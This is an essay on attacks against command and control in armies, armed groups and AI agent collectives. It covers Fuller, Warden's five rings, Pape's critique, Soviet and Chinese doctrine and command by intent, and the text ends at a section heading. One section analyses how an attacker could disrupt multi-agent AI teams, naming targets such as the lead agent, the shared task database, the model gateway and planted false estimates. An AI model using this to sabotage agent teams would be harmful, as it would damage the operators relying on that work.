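# Attacking command and control to break up armies, armed groups and AI collectives

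## What command and control is, and the ways to attack it

An attack on command and control is an attempt to defeat an organised opponent by disabling the means its members use to coordinate, instead of destroying the members one by one. Armies do this by killing commanders, bombing headquarters, interfering with radio traffic and sending false orders. Police and technology companies do something similar to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take instructions from a criminal operator. The best-known military theory of such attacks is the five rings model of John Warden, a US Air Force officer who put the enemy's leadership in the central ring. AI developers now run teams of up to a thousand AI agents on a single job, and in principle an attacker could use the same methods against these teams.

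Command and control means the people, rules and communications through which a collective decides what to do and gets its members to do it. This definition includes collectives that have no commander. Military definitions are narrower because they start from a commander. The U.S. Army's manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly ..." over the forces under that commander, and lists people, processes, networks and command posts as the parts of the system. That edition also brought back the term "command and control". For some years the Army had used "mission command" for the function, the computer systems and a philosophy of leadership, which caused confusion, according to its article *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The Marine Corps Association summarises the Marines' definition as how a commander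 recognises what needs doing and sees that it happens.

### A brigade at a river

A brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, might have to cross a river against a defender on the far bank. Its commander wants one battalion to start crossing at each of two sites at 5 a.m. The defender has a single reserve, an hour's drive from either site. If both battalions cross at five, the reserve can meet only one of them at six, and the other faces little opposition. If the southern battalion starts at seven instead, the reserve can fight at the northern site for an hour before the southern crossing begins.

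The two versions differ in coherence, the degree to which a collective's members act in ways that fit together and serve the same aim. The soldiers may be equally brave and skilled in both.

The headquarters decides to cross at two sites and sets the hour. It also allocates scarce equipment, so if the brigade can build only one bridge, the headquarters chooses which battalion gets it. Because reports from both sites reach the headquarters, its staff can see that the northern crossing has failed and send the bridge south. The links (radios, cables, messengers) carry orders out and reports back, and they let the two battalion commanders talk to each other directly. If the links fail, the headquarters can't tell anyone its plan. The battalions could use the links to coordinate without a headquarters, if they had time and could agree on who gets the bridge.

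A group can stay coordinated after its command and control system fails. Once two battalions have the order to cross at five, they need neither the headquarters nor the radio until something unexpected happens. Armies that practise command by intent tell subordinates the purpose and let them choose the method, hoping to extend the time they can work together without new orders.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control* includes an invented battle in which a general turns a whole division in a new direction. His operations officer lists what has to change: intelligence collection, artillery plans, supply, air support, the reserve, and a new set of short orders. The enemy doesn't cause all of the trouble in the story. One platoon commander keeps radioing for instructions, hears "wait out", and then receives orders that send her to each place too late. Coordination in a working army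 is already patchy, so an attacker has to make it worse than the army is used to coping with.

### Four routes of attack

An attacker who wants to spoil the crossing without fighting both battalions can remove the coordinator, cut the links, corrupt the messages, or destroy what the whole system depends on. How the brigade can recover depends largely on what the attack leaves intact.

The coordinator is the member or service that assigns tasks to the others or passes on their messages, which here means the brigade commander and staff. Decapitation means killing, capturing or disabling the coordinator. A shell that hits the command post leaves both battalions at full strength, with their boats, radios and existing orders. The deputy commander also survives if he or she was elsewhere. The damage depends a good deal on timing. The brigade may hardly be affected at half past five, when both battalions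 are doing what they rehearsed, but a strike the evening before, when nobody has yet chosen the sites, leaves them with no plan to follow.

An attacker can cut the links between a coordinator and its members by jamming radio signals, severing a cable, wrecking a relay station or catching a messenger. The coordinator survives, and the members still have their last orders. Coordination usually returns if the link does. Until then, the members cannot learn that anything has changed, and they cannot tell from silence alone why they hear nothing. In the Marine Corps story, a company commander cannot find the neighbouring unit, Echo Company, by radio or on his electronic map. Echo may be badly lost, or somebody may have entered the wrong code into its transmitters. The commander sends a sergeant to look, a slow link that does not depend on the map.

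Corrupting the messages leaves the command system intact and depends on its links working. The southern battalion receives an order, apparently from brigade, that moves its crossing to seven. Nobody has been killed and the radios still work, so nobody has a reason to switch to an emergency plan. Even after someone notices the deception, a careful officer will want to confirm each later order before acting on it, which takes time. False information can also arise without an enemy. In the Marine Corps story, sensors reported six hours of heavy enemy helicopter traffic along one route in terrible weather, but the source was a row of power lines blowing in the wind. The general avoided the mistake because his intelligence staff had already checked.

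The remaining route is to destroy the electricity, machines, fuel and supplies the system runs on. This leaves the chain of command and the plan intact, so a brigade without fuel still knows where it should go but cannot get there. Generators and stockpiles delay the effect, sometimes long enough to matter. This kind of attack is also the closest to ordinary destruction, because the tanks need fuel as much as the command post does. Afterwards it may be hard to tell whether the brigade stopped because it could not coordinate or because it could not move.

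Real attacks seldom use only one method. A bomb on a headquarters can kill the commander, wreck the radios and burn the maps all at once. A historian who wants to know which loss mattered can observe only their combined effect.

### Four results

Suppose the attack succeeds, in the sense that something visibly goes wrong for the brigade. That could mean any of the following.

| Result | At the river | What a researcher might measure |
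|---|---|---|
| A pause in coordination | The deputy takes over and the crossing starts four hours late | Time until the units act together again |
| Worse performance | Both battalions cross, with twice the losses | Losses, ground taken, attacks per month |
| Collapse of the organisation | The battalions stop answering to any brigade, and soldiers drift home | Whether the organisation still exists some years later |
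| Political surrender | The government that sent the brigade accepts the enemy's terms | Who conceded what |

Each of these can happen without the others. A government can surrender while its brigades are intact and willing to fight, and a brigade can fall apart without its government conceding anything. A four-hour pause may decide the battle if the defender has troops ready to use it, and may achieve nothing otherwise.

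Studies of these attacks disagree partly because they measure different results. Suppose a government kills the leader of an armed group in March. An analyst who counts the group's attacks through April finds a sharp drop and reports success. Another counts over two years and finds a rise, because local cells have started attacking whenever they like. A third finds that the group still exists and records a failure. All three can be right. The rise is especially hard to interpret, because more attacks with less direction would mean the group performed better on one measure and worse on another, while its coherence fell throughout.

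### Distributed and decentralised

A collective is distributed if its members or machines are in many locations, and decentralised if many of its members make the decisions. People often use the words as synonyms, but a bank with 500 branches whose head office must approve every loan is distributed without being decentralised. If one branch burns down, the other 499 can keep lending, but if the head office is cut off, no branch can lend. A committee that meets in one room is decentralised without being distributed, so it can still make decisions after losing a member, but one attack on the room could stop it from deciding anything.

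Armies can make the same mistake as the bank. Troops scatter to survive artillery, but scattering does not protect their decision-making if every move still needs one officer's permission. In the Marine Corps story, the platoon commander reaches a hill she has orders to attack, sees that it is deserted, and reports this. Her company replies that the bombardment of the hill will begin at half past three, as scheduled.

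### A team of AI agents

An AI collective consists of many AI agents, often copies of one model, working towards a common aim. Each agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line and a file editor, so it can act on a computer, see the result and act again.

Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, ran an AI collective in August 2026. In 11 days, dozens of Claude agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995 with a 129-page proof written for human readers. The agents had to spell out every step in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. They wrote 13 million lines of it, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude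 Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026).

Anthropic says the mathematical input from the researcher, Tianyi Peng, consisted of occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. According to its timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that any human wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

Most of the coordination ran through Prove2Me, a software platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Its shared graph links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which unproved parts were ready for work. They could also search plain-language descriptions of what the team had already proved and reuse those results.

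Several attempts had failed before Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, adds that they duplicated one another's work. Nobody had attacked them, and they could still prove theorems. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from their abandoned attempts. The agents looked a lot like a collective with capable members but no working command and control.

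This is weaker evidence about attack than it may seem. Prove2Me also made Lean's checking faster, so the missing graph may not explain the whole failure. Agents that never had a shared plan also differ from agents that lose one halfway through, after a week of organised work.

In November Martin described a second experiment, with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering. It took 28.7 hours, but the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The team was distributed, with each agent working in its own sandbox, a sealed-off environment on a separate virtual machine with no internet access. Anthropic had found that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. At that size, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

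The team was much less decentralised. Anthropic made one agent the lead, told it to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the other 999 to expect work from it. The helpers claimed tasks through a shared database, so the lead may not have decided everything. But they all depended on that database and on one file repository, and reached both through one gateway that also carried their calls to the Claude model. The August team was nearly the opposite, with many agents choosing their own work and a single platform keeping the record.

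Peng would be the usual military target for an attacker on the August team, but he was probably a poor one, since the agents worked without him most of the time. The Prove2Me graph looks like a better target, given the early failures. However, each statement and each proof was stored in a separate file, so agents that still had the files might be able to rebuild the graph. Submitting false proofs would achieve little, because Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever submits it.

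Plans and estimates are easier to corrupt than proofs, because Lean cannot check whether a true statement is useful to the project or how long it will take to prove. The agents had some protection because they usually checked one another's statements before anyone worked on them, and they caught several false ones early this way. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma a colleague had estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem the project had estimated at months. That was a single honest mistake, so it doesn't show how the agents would cope with someone feeding in hundreds of plausible bad estimates. An outage of the servers that ran the model would have stopped every agent at once, though perhaps only until the servers came back.

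In the November team the lead is a more tempting target than Peng was. If the lead had disappeared after ten hours, 999 helpers would have kept running, and the tasks and notes would still have been in the database. Any helper could in principle have read them and started assigning work. It is an open question whether one would have done so, and whether the other 998 would have accepted its assignments.

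## The theory that striking leaders and communications paralyses an enemy

In May 1918 J.F.C. Fuller, a British staff officer who specialised in tanks, completed a plan for winning the First World War the following year. Heavy tanks would pin the German front-line troops in place while faster ones drove past them to attack the headquarters in the rear. The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg* puts the fast group at 800 tanks and lists their targets as division, corps and army headquarters. Fuller thought an army drew its power from the will of its commander and staff. "Cut that will off and the army will be paralyzed", he wrote, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Plan 1919*. An ordinary attack on the trenches would follow once the confusion had spread.

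Fuller wanted the Germans' signals left working because he expected officers under attack to pass on bad news and spread panic to their neighbours. Cutting the telephone lines would have kept the panic local. The plan was never tested, as the war ended in November 1918. It also relied on a tank that could reach 20 miles an hour, almost three times the speed of the fastest British tank of the time, according to History of War's *Medium D tank*.

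Fuller hoped for what military writers call strategic paralysis, in which an enemy still has forces but can no longer direct them to any purpose. *John Boyd and John Warden* (Fadok, 1995) treats it as a separate kind of strategy from destroying an army in battle or wearing it down. Airmen took up the idea because aircraft could fly over the trenches. *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West, 1999) recounts how teachers at the US school in the 1930s proposed bombing an enemy's vital industries, expecting a strained war economy to break down and civilians to lose heart. Two generations later, John Warden also looked for a few vital points but focused on the government. As a cadet he had read Fuller's book on Alexander the Great, which convinced him that attacking the commander could defeat an army.

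### The five rings

Warden drew up his model in late 1988 and set it out in a 1995 article, "The Enemy as a System". The model divides any organisation that can direct and sustain itself into five rings. Warden meant it to cover guerrilla groups as well as industrial states, and illustrated it with a drug cartel and an electricity company.

| Ring, from the centre outwards | A state | A drug cartel | An electricity company |
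|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Government, its communications and security | The leader, with the same | Central control |
| Essential systems | Energy, food, money | Coca and the means of processing it | Fuel or water power coming in, electricity going out |
| Infrastructure | Roads, airfields, factories | Roads, air routes, sea lanes | Transmission lines |
| Population | The people | Growers, processors, distributors | Workers |
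| Fielded forces | Army, police, firefighters | Street soldiers | Repair crews |

Warden puts leadership at the centre because it directs the other rings and because only leaders can concede anything. He wrote that leaders "must be the figurative, and sometimes the literal, target of our every action" (quoted in Pietrucha, 2015, *The Five-Ring Circus*). They are the figurative target when, for example, a planner cannot reach a president and may bomb power stations instead to change the president's mind. According to Fadok, Warden expected the loss of the leadership to paralyse the whole system, while damage to an outer ring would paralyse part of it and put pressure on the leaders.

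A ring is too big to bomb, so the planner has to divide it again. Electricity is an essential system of the state, and the company that supplies it has five rings of its own. The company's control room also has five: a manager, a power supply, cables, staff and guards. The planners keep dividing until they find a part that a weapon can hit and whose loss would stop the ring from working. Warden called such a point a centre of gravity, a term he took from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war. Some of these points, such as the cable that joins a ministry to an army headquarters, lie between rings.

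Warden thought a state had only a few hundred vital targets at this level, with perhaps ten aiming points each. These targets tend to be expensive and hard to repair, with few spares. An attacker who hits one or two a day gives the defender time to move equipment, strengthen defences and send every repair crew to the same place. Warden therefore proposed parallel attack, which means striking many targets at nearly the same time so that the enemy cannot repair or adapt between blows. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects* explains the name by comparison with electrical circuits. In a series circuit, the current has to pass through each light bulb to reach the next, while in a parallel circuit all the bulbs light at once. Earlier air campaigns worked in series, destroying the outer defences before going on to the valuable targets.

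An invented example shows why timing could matter so much. A country has 60 telephone exchanges and enough crews to repair three a day, so the crews can keep up with an attacker who hits two a day. If the attacker instead hits 45 in one night, full repair takes 15 days, and 24 exchanges are still out of service after a week. The attacker has used no more bombs than the slower campaign would use in just over three weeks. But 15 exchanges survived the night, and the crews can repair the six that the government needs most in the first two days, so the outage that matters may last much less than 15 days.

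### The argument and its first two premises

Set out as premises, the case for a quick victory by this route is:

1. The enemy works as a system, so damage to one part spreads to the rest.
2. The leadership directs the other parts.
3. An attacker can reach the leadership or the links it uses.
4. The enemy cannot make good the loss before the attacker has taken advantage of it.
5. Paralysis gives the attacker the political result it wants.

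Critics object that Warden's five-ring diagram leaves out too much, though few deny that an enemy is in some sense a system. Fadok cites the historian Eliot Cohen, who complained that this style of analysis treats the enemy as "a passive collection of targets" and assumes that the enemy resembles the planner. Warden replies that the five rings are only a starting point, and that repeatedly subdividing them brings out whatever is peculiar to one society. That fairly answers the charge of crudeness, but it means the analysis depends mostly on somebody who knows the country finding the right connections. The diagram will look just as neat if the planner gets them wrong.

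Defenders also dispute what the order of the rings means. Notes on the essay collection *Airpower Reborn*, to which Warden contributed, call it a mischaracterisation to read the inner rings as more important than the outer ones. They present the categories as a way for planners to see how targets affect one another. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 1995 article, in which Warden called the central ring the most important. It is easier to defend, but it gives no particular reason to attack leaders.

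In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the American political scientist Robert Pape made the fullest case against the claim that leaders direct everything else. He argued that a modern war is too large and complicated for anyone to run from a capital. National leaders decide where the main effort goes and approve plans that others have written. President Lyndon Johnson did pick bombing targets in Vietnam, but he did not try to manage the ground war from day to day, and could not have done so. Theatre commanders also often have predelegation, meaning authority granted in advance to act if they lose contact with their superiors.

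Pape thought the size of modern armies limits how much command even dictators, who dislike sharing power, can keep to themselves. His example was Stalin, who could not find out what was happening in the battle for Moscow in the autumn of 1941, so he sent General Georgi Zhukov to the front to assess the situation and give orders. Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel, makes a similar point about government as a whole, arguing that even a totalitarian state has to spread its means of control widely to function.

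The Moscow example is better evidence about losing communications than about losing leaders, because Stalin was alive and everyone accepted his right to send Zhukov. If a bomb had killed him that week, his generals might have fought on under their existing orders, but it is much less clear who could have moved reserves between fronts. Pape's argument shows that an army can do without its capital for a while, though how long depends on when it next needs a decision that only the capital can make.

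The power to end a war is also sometimes divided. A government may want to stop while its army or people carry on, or the reverse. *Warden Vs Pape* (Bence, 2000) gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which American public opinion forced a withdrawal. Warden accepted that a leadership ring could contain rival organisations and factions, and he wanted planners to break it down into them. But each division adds people and offices to the target list and makes the enemy less like a body with one brain.

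### Reaching the leaders, and keeping them cut off

Pape used "decapitation" for three plans: killing the enemy's leaders, helping their domestic opponents overthrow them, and cutting them off from their forces. He thought all three were likely to fail, for different reasons.

Wartime leaders are hard to kill because they are well guarded and change their movements without warning. American troops on the ground took days to find Manuel Noriega after invading Panama in 1989. Killing a leader from the air was harder still, because he could leave between the sighting and the strike. By 1996 Pape could find only one important wartime leader whom an enemy military had deliberately hunted down and killed, the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto. The Americans shot down his aircraft in 1943, but his death did not change the outcome of the war.

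This part of the case is dated, because drones can now watch a building for days and fire within minutes, which leaves much less time between finding a leader and striking. Pape has not changed his conclusion. In 2022 he wrote in *Hammer and Anvil* that precision weapons had failed to make leadership decapitation effective except against "a rare type of terrorist group". If he is right, decapitation fails mostly because of what happens after the leader is dead.

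Communication links are easier to find than leaders, but there are many more of them. A strategic order can be as short as "Withdraw behind the river by Friday", which a courier can carry as well as a fibre-optic cable can. Pape listed land lines, radio, couriers and face-to-face meetings as substitutes for one another. He also pointed out that big strategic changes take days or weeks to prepare, so a half-day delay in delivering an order seldom does much harm.

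Pape compared moving armies within a theatre to running a railway, with heavy loads, few routes and a tight schedule, so that one blockage causes trouble for a long time. Directing a war at the national level is more like a journey by car, where the driver can take another road, borrow another car or go tomorrow. The comparison partly supports Warden, and Pape agreed that attacks on headquarters and transport behind the front could matter greatly when the front was moving and both sides were racing to concentrate troops. Against a static front, the attacker would have to cut off the forward troops almost completely. Links lower in the chain of command carry more traffic, and the units below them notice a delay sooner.

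Warden answered the point about substitutes by arguing that an attacker who hit everything at once would leave the enemy no chance to react. He thought that the cycle of action and reaction Clausewitz described, and the accidents and misunderstandings Clausewitz called friction, belonged to an age of slow, inaccurate bombing. Fadok doubted that an opening attack, however fast, could keep the enemy from reacting in a real war.

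Whether parallel attack can prevent repair depends largely on whether repair means restoring the equipment or just the ability to send orders. The surviving exchanges are hard to replace, as Warden said of such targets, but the government only needs some way of getting an order to a general. Parallel attack may overwhelm the crews who mend the equipment, yet a driver could still deliver a written order. It works best against functions that have no crude substitute, such as guiding air defence missiles or timing an attack by several divisions to the minute.

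### From paralysis to a concession

Even if a strike leaves the enemy's government unable to direct its forces, the attacker still needs someone to carry out what it wants, which is usually a withdrawal or a change of policy.

Warden described two ways to impose a new policy on an enemy, and they conflict. An attacker can inflict damage until the leaders choose to give in, which requires leaders who are alive and able to send the order to stop. Or the attacker can paralyse the system so thoroughly that the leaders' consent no longer matters. Nobody on the other side may then be able to order a ceasefire, and soldiers with ammunition and old orders can go on fighting. The attacker would need its own people there to put the new policy into effect, which means the expensive ground campaign that the bombing was meant to avoid.

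If a leader is killed, the successor may continue the same policies. Pape argued that outsiders tend to overestimate how much a war is driven by one person, partly because some of their intelligence comes from dissidents inside the country, who have an interest in playing down public support for the leader's policies. Germany fought on for eight days after Hitler's suicide, with its armies already beaten. An attacker also can't easily predict who will take over. Pape noted that the most detailed study of the Soviet succession in the late 1970s hardly mentioned the three men who followed Leonid Brezhnev.

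Strikes on leaders and communications don't reliably lead to a coup either. Pape argues that officers rarely move against a government during a war until they are sure it has lost, because they would otherwise be blamed for the defeat. Bombing the telephone network also makes a coup harder to organise, since plotters need to communicate. In 1991, US planners hoped that air attacks on Baghdad would bring down Saddam Hussein, but he stayed in power until 2003.

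Then there is morale, which Warden left out on purpose. He wrote combat effectiveness as a product:

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

If physical strength falls to zero, so does its product with morale, however determined the enemy is. Warden preferred to work on the physical term because a planner can find out where a bridge is but knows almost nothing about morale. But an army that has lost half its physical strength and kept all its morale is still at 50%, and may be able to hold a city. Fadok observed that driving the physical term to zero means annihilating the enemy, a strategy Warden considered rare, difficult and morally troubling.

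### Warden's reply to Pape

Warden replied to Pape in the journal *Security Studies* in the winter of 1997–98. According to War on the Rocks, Warden argued that Pape had undervalued decapitation and focused too much on defeating armies in the field, although many conflicts are about more than control of territory.

The point about territory is strong. Pape prefers denial, which means persuading an enemy that its military plan cannot work. In Pape's later summary, air power smashes an enemy army that has massed to face ground troops, and the ground troops defeat it if it scatters. This makes sense when a state is trying to take or hold land. In a dispute over a weapons programme or support for militants abroad, there may be no invasion to defeat, and the attacker then has to influence the government's decision some other way. Pape's theory does not explain how to do that, but this does not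 show that attacks on leadership would work.

The reply also shows that Warden never relied on killing one man. West cites the reply when describing Instant Thunder, the plan that Warden's staff drew up after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The plan's centres of gravity included electricity, petrol supplies and weapons of mass destruction. Warden expected their destruction to leave Iraq's leaders unable to resist American policy. This theory is broader than the one its critics sometimes attack. It is also harder to test, because if an enemy gives in after attacks on all five rings, it is difficult to tell which of the attacks mattered.

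Bence, a US Air Force major, thought Warden's and Pape's theories were complementary, since the leadership decides when to stop fighting and the army allows it to refuse. He advised attacking both together, which is sensible for an air force with enough aircraft. But this gives up Warden's distinctive claim that striking the leadership could spare the attacker most of the fighting against the army.

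In *Strategy and Airpower*, Warden (2011) still held to the theory, urging airmen to aim as directly as they could at the end they wanted from a war and to stop thinking in terms of battles.

### Doctrines that attack the links

John Boyd, a retired US fighter pilot and Warden's contemporary, instead saw the weak point in the connections between an enemy's many centres of strength. He thought these centres drew their power from working together, so an attacker who broke the connections could make them useless to each other without damaging them. Boyd gave few practical details, but two large armies have built doctrines on a similar idea.

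The Soviet army called its version radio-electronic combat. Specialist units listened for enemy transmissions and worked out where they came from. The staff could then shell, bomb or jam each command post, radio net or radar, feed it false signals, or leave it alone and keep listening, since a destroyed radio yields no more intelligence. Jamming was quick and took few resources, but it worked only while the jammer was transmitting. Artillery did lasting damage but needed an accurate position. A US Army manual of 1984, *The Soviet Army: Operations and Tactics*, estimated that the Soviets aimed to destroy or disrupt at least half of an enemy's systems for command, control and weapons direction.

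The Soviets expected the failure of an army's radios to delay its response, not to make its government surrender. An enemy division would learn of a breakthrough late and send its reserve to the wrong place, or lose its artillery support for a few hours. Soviet tanks would exploit the delay, even if the enemy could recover afterwards. The attack therefore has to achieve far less than in Warden's theory, but it is largely wasted if no ground force is ready to move.

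China's People's Liberation Army has a wider version. Jeffrey Engstrom of the research organisation RAND described it in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a study based on Chinese military writing. Chinese theorists see modern war as a contest between whole "operational systems", each made up of parts for command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support. System destruction warfare is their account of how to win it. Engstrom found four kinds of target in the literature:

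- the flow of information within the enemy's system, such as its data links
- the system's essential functions, including command, reconnaissance and firepower
- the physical sites and networks that hold the system together
- the timing of its operations, from spotting a target through striking it to assessing the damage.

The last of these is the least like anything in Warden's work. An attacker could leave every headquarters standing and still gain if target reports reached the missile batteries ten minutes after the targets had moved. The Chinese writers expect that after a successful attack, most of the enemy's ships, aircraft and missiles will still work but will no longer work together. They want their own system to stay robust and adapt faster than the enemy's. Both sides therefore make repairs throughout the war, whereas Warden wanted to end it before the enemy could begin repairing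 anything.

Engstrom's sources describe how Chinese officers think they should fight, but China has not fought a large war since 1979. The Soviet army never used its doctrine against NATO, its main expected opponent. In both cases, the expectations about how an enemy would behave after a strike on its leaders and communications are informed guesses.

### How fast organisations repair themselves

Fuller expected panic within hours, the Soviets wanted a delay at the critical moment, and Warden needed the paralysis to last until a government gave way. Each assumed something about how long an organisation takes to recover, but none could derive that time from their theories, and neither could Pape. He had good reasons to think that strategic communications would come back quickly, but he drew them from past wars and past equipment.

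To recover from an attack, people have to realise that the silence isn't just a flat battery, settle who is in charge, find a way to reach one another, and then catch up on what changed while they were out of touch. A spare radio only helps them reach one another. Repeated attacks could speed up recovery because staff get practice, or slow it down because experienced deputies die.

A planner who divides an enemy into rings can miss how well it would function without its leaders. Two armies might have the same number of headquarters, the same radios and the same chain of command on paper, but deputies in one rehearse taking over every month, while the last officer who acted without permission in the other went to prison. The planner would produce much the same list of targets for both.

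## How command by intent keeps forces acting together when orders stop

After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers spent decades working out how to command troops too far away to supervise. Under their approach, a commander gave each subordinate a goal, the resources and a deadline, and let him choose the method. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. The Germans wrote the approach, called *Auftragstaktik*, into their regulations in 1888, and the U.S. Army traces its own doctrine of mission command back to it.

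The reformers worried mainly about distance and confusion, not about enemies targeting generals. Under an American regulation of 1905, officers were to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change in the meantime. The same method also helps when an attack on command and control stops orders from arriving at all. Units need their headquarters less, although it is still as easy to hit.

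### What a statement of intent contains

The intent is a paragraph in an order, kept short because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. According to the U.S. Army's manual *ADP 6-0*, it can cover the purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the end state, which is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. Key tasks are those the force must carry out as a whole, such as controlling certain ground, and the commander gives the reason for each. Commanders write the intent themselves and, if they can, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask what it means. The rest of the order still sets tasks, times and boundaries where units have to coordinate.

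A battalion commander learns the aims of both the brigade and the division above it. If the brigade's aim becomes impossible, the commander needs the division's aim to judge which substitute is worth attempting. Michael Straight, a US Air Force officer, wrote in Airpower Journal (1996) that every Marine had to know the intent two levels up. The Air Force was less consistent. Its air tasking order, which assigned missions and targets to aircrews, often left out the reason for a mission, so a pilot who found the target already destroyed would have had little basis for choosing another.

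Straight thought that adding a few words to an order to explain why it matters could keep forces acting together when communications fail. In his example, a controller diverts a flight of F-15 fighters towards low, fast aircraft that threaten a friendly formation, and adds that no other flight is in a position to engage. If the radio then fails, the flight leader still knows that turning back would leave the formation without fighters to protect it from those aircraft.

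### Losing contact and getting it back

A unit that loses contact first tries other ways to communicate. American units agree on these in advance in a PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) plan. The military leadership website From the Green Notebook notes that a unit needs separate plans for its superiors, subordinates and neighbours, since they have different equipment. A battalion might start with a satellite link, switch to radio, then to telephone, and finally send an officer by truck.

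Under the U.S. Army's doctrine, subordinates keep following their orders, even if they lose contact with their commander, until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. They then judge whether a different action would serve the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the force. If there is time and a working link, they tell the commander what they propose. If they cannot get through, they must act anyway, because initiative is "required, not just permitted". They are supposed to practise using initiative beforehand by announcing what they are about to do and then doing it unless the commander objects.

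While the link is down, the unit's neighbours matter as much as its headquarters, because their plans may depend on what it does. A messenger sent to them can be more useful than one sent to the rear. When contact returns, the unit reports what has changed and what it has done, and the commander works out how this affects the other units. If headquarters issues new orders before it has heard these reports, it will base them on out-of-date information.

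### The broken bridge

Suppose the brigade from the earlier example has crossed its river and faces a canal with a road bridge in the south and a railway bridge five kilometres to the north. Enemy reinforcements will reach the far bank by evening. The rest of the division is still crossing the river behind the brigade and will need until midnight to finish. Each battalion is to cross one bridge at noon and attack a town on the far side. An engineer company waits in the rear with a portable bridge. The radios fail at 11.40, and ten minutes later the enemy blows up the road bridge.

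In one version, the brigade's order gives each unit its route, time and target. In the other, the order gives the same tasks but adds a paragraph: "Keep enemy reinforcements away from the river until midnight, so that the division can finish crossing. By dark, the enemy must not hold a usable bridge over the canal. We are attacking the town because it is the easiest place to stop them."

| Unit | With the detailed order | With the intent order |
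|---|---|---|
| Southern battalion | Stops at the water, calls brigade and waits | Leaves a company to watch the gap and drives the rest to the railway bridge |
| Northern battalion | Crosses at noon and attacks the town alone | Crosses at noon, hears no attack from the south and falls back to hold the railway bridge |
| Engineers | Stay in the rear | Drive to the broken bridge, where the company on watch tells them not to replace it |

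Everyone obeys the detailed order, and it is a disaster for the northern battalion. Its attack relied on the garrison having to defend in two directions, but the battalion now faces the whole garrison, with nobody guarding the bridge behind it.

With the intent order, the two battalions end up at the same bridge without communicating. The southern commander works out that the enemy can't use the destroyed bridge, so the danger has moved north. The northern commander doesn't hear the gunfire he expected and concludes that one battalion will not take the town but might still keep the canal closed. Both can make these decisions because they know the division's aim. If they had known only that the brigade wanted the town, the southern commander might have spent the afternoon looking for boats to get his battalion there.

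The example is a favorable case for command by intent because only one bridge was left, so both commanders had an obvious place to go. With two bridges left, they could have gone to the same one and left the other open. The U.S. Army lists river crossings, helicopter assaults and breaches of fortified obstacles among the operations that may need tighter central control, because many units have to coordinate in a short time.

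The paratroopers who landed in Sicily on the night of 9 July 1943 had an easier kind of task. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 of them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked the nearest German or Italian targets, cut telephone lines and set up roadblocks. According to the U.S. Army's account, the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The account comes from the Army's own manual, so the example was probably chosen to flatter, but it does show that lost contact does least harm when groups don't need to know what the others are doing. Almost any damage to the defenders in Sicily helped, whereas the two battalions at the canal had to know what the other was doing.

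### What has to be in place beforehand

A brigade commander can write a statement of intent in an hour, but the northern battalion commander's ability to use it takes years to develop. That officer must be competent enough to judge that the town is too strong for one battalion, and must trust that the southern battalion isn't just late. Both commanders need the same understanding of where the bridges are and what the division is doing behind them. The northern commander must also expect the brigade to defend a decision to call off an attack.

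The U.S. Army treats shared understanding as perishable and tells commanders to accept honest mistakes in training, before a mistake gets people killed. Commanders have to start this work before the radios fail.

An exercise with four US Army battalions gives an idea of how often intent gets lost even without an enemy. Each battalion commander issued orders to four company commanders, who had a week to plan. Each company commander then received two surprise reports. In one, something had blocked their task, and in the other they had finished it easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders thought the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. A stricter count, which left out lucky matches and responses that differed in substance, gave 11.

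These officers had served under their battalion commander for anywhere from a week to 21 months, with no clear difference in the results. This counts against the view that familiarity produces understanding, though 16 officers are too few to settle it. Those who did well tended to go back to the written intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Coordination requires working communications, so a real attack on them could produce worse results. Experiments that degrade a team's communications test this more directly.

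Armies have also found it easier to announce this method than to practise it. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admitted that many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training for leaving junior leaders little chance to lead. Haller (2025), in *Complexity Leadership in Military Command and Control*, blames a culture in which superiors expect continual achievement, so officers avoid experiments that might fail. Eitan Shamir, a scholar of military command, concluded that the American, British and Israeli armies had all taught the method without breaking their older habits. The Israeli army had once practised it but could not revive it.

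The US Army is also trying to keep its links working. In July 2026 it announced that it was ready to extend a new command system across the force, with shared data and more resilient communications (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). With better links, though, a general who can see every platoon on a screen may start directing platoons, which gives their leaders less practice at deciding for themselves. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, an article for Marines, argues that the more likely communications are to fail, the more responsibility commanders have for using intent well.

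### Old aims, clashing choices and a soldier nobody could recall

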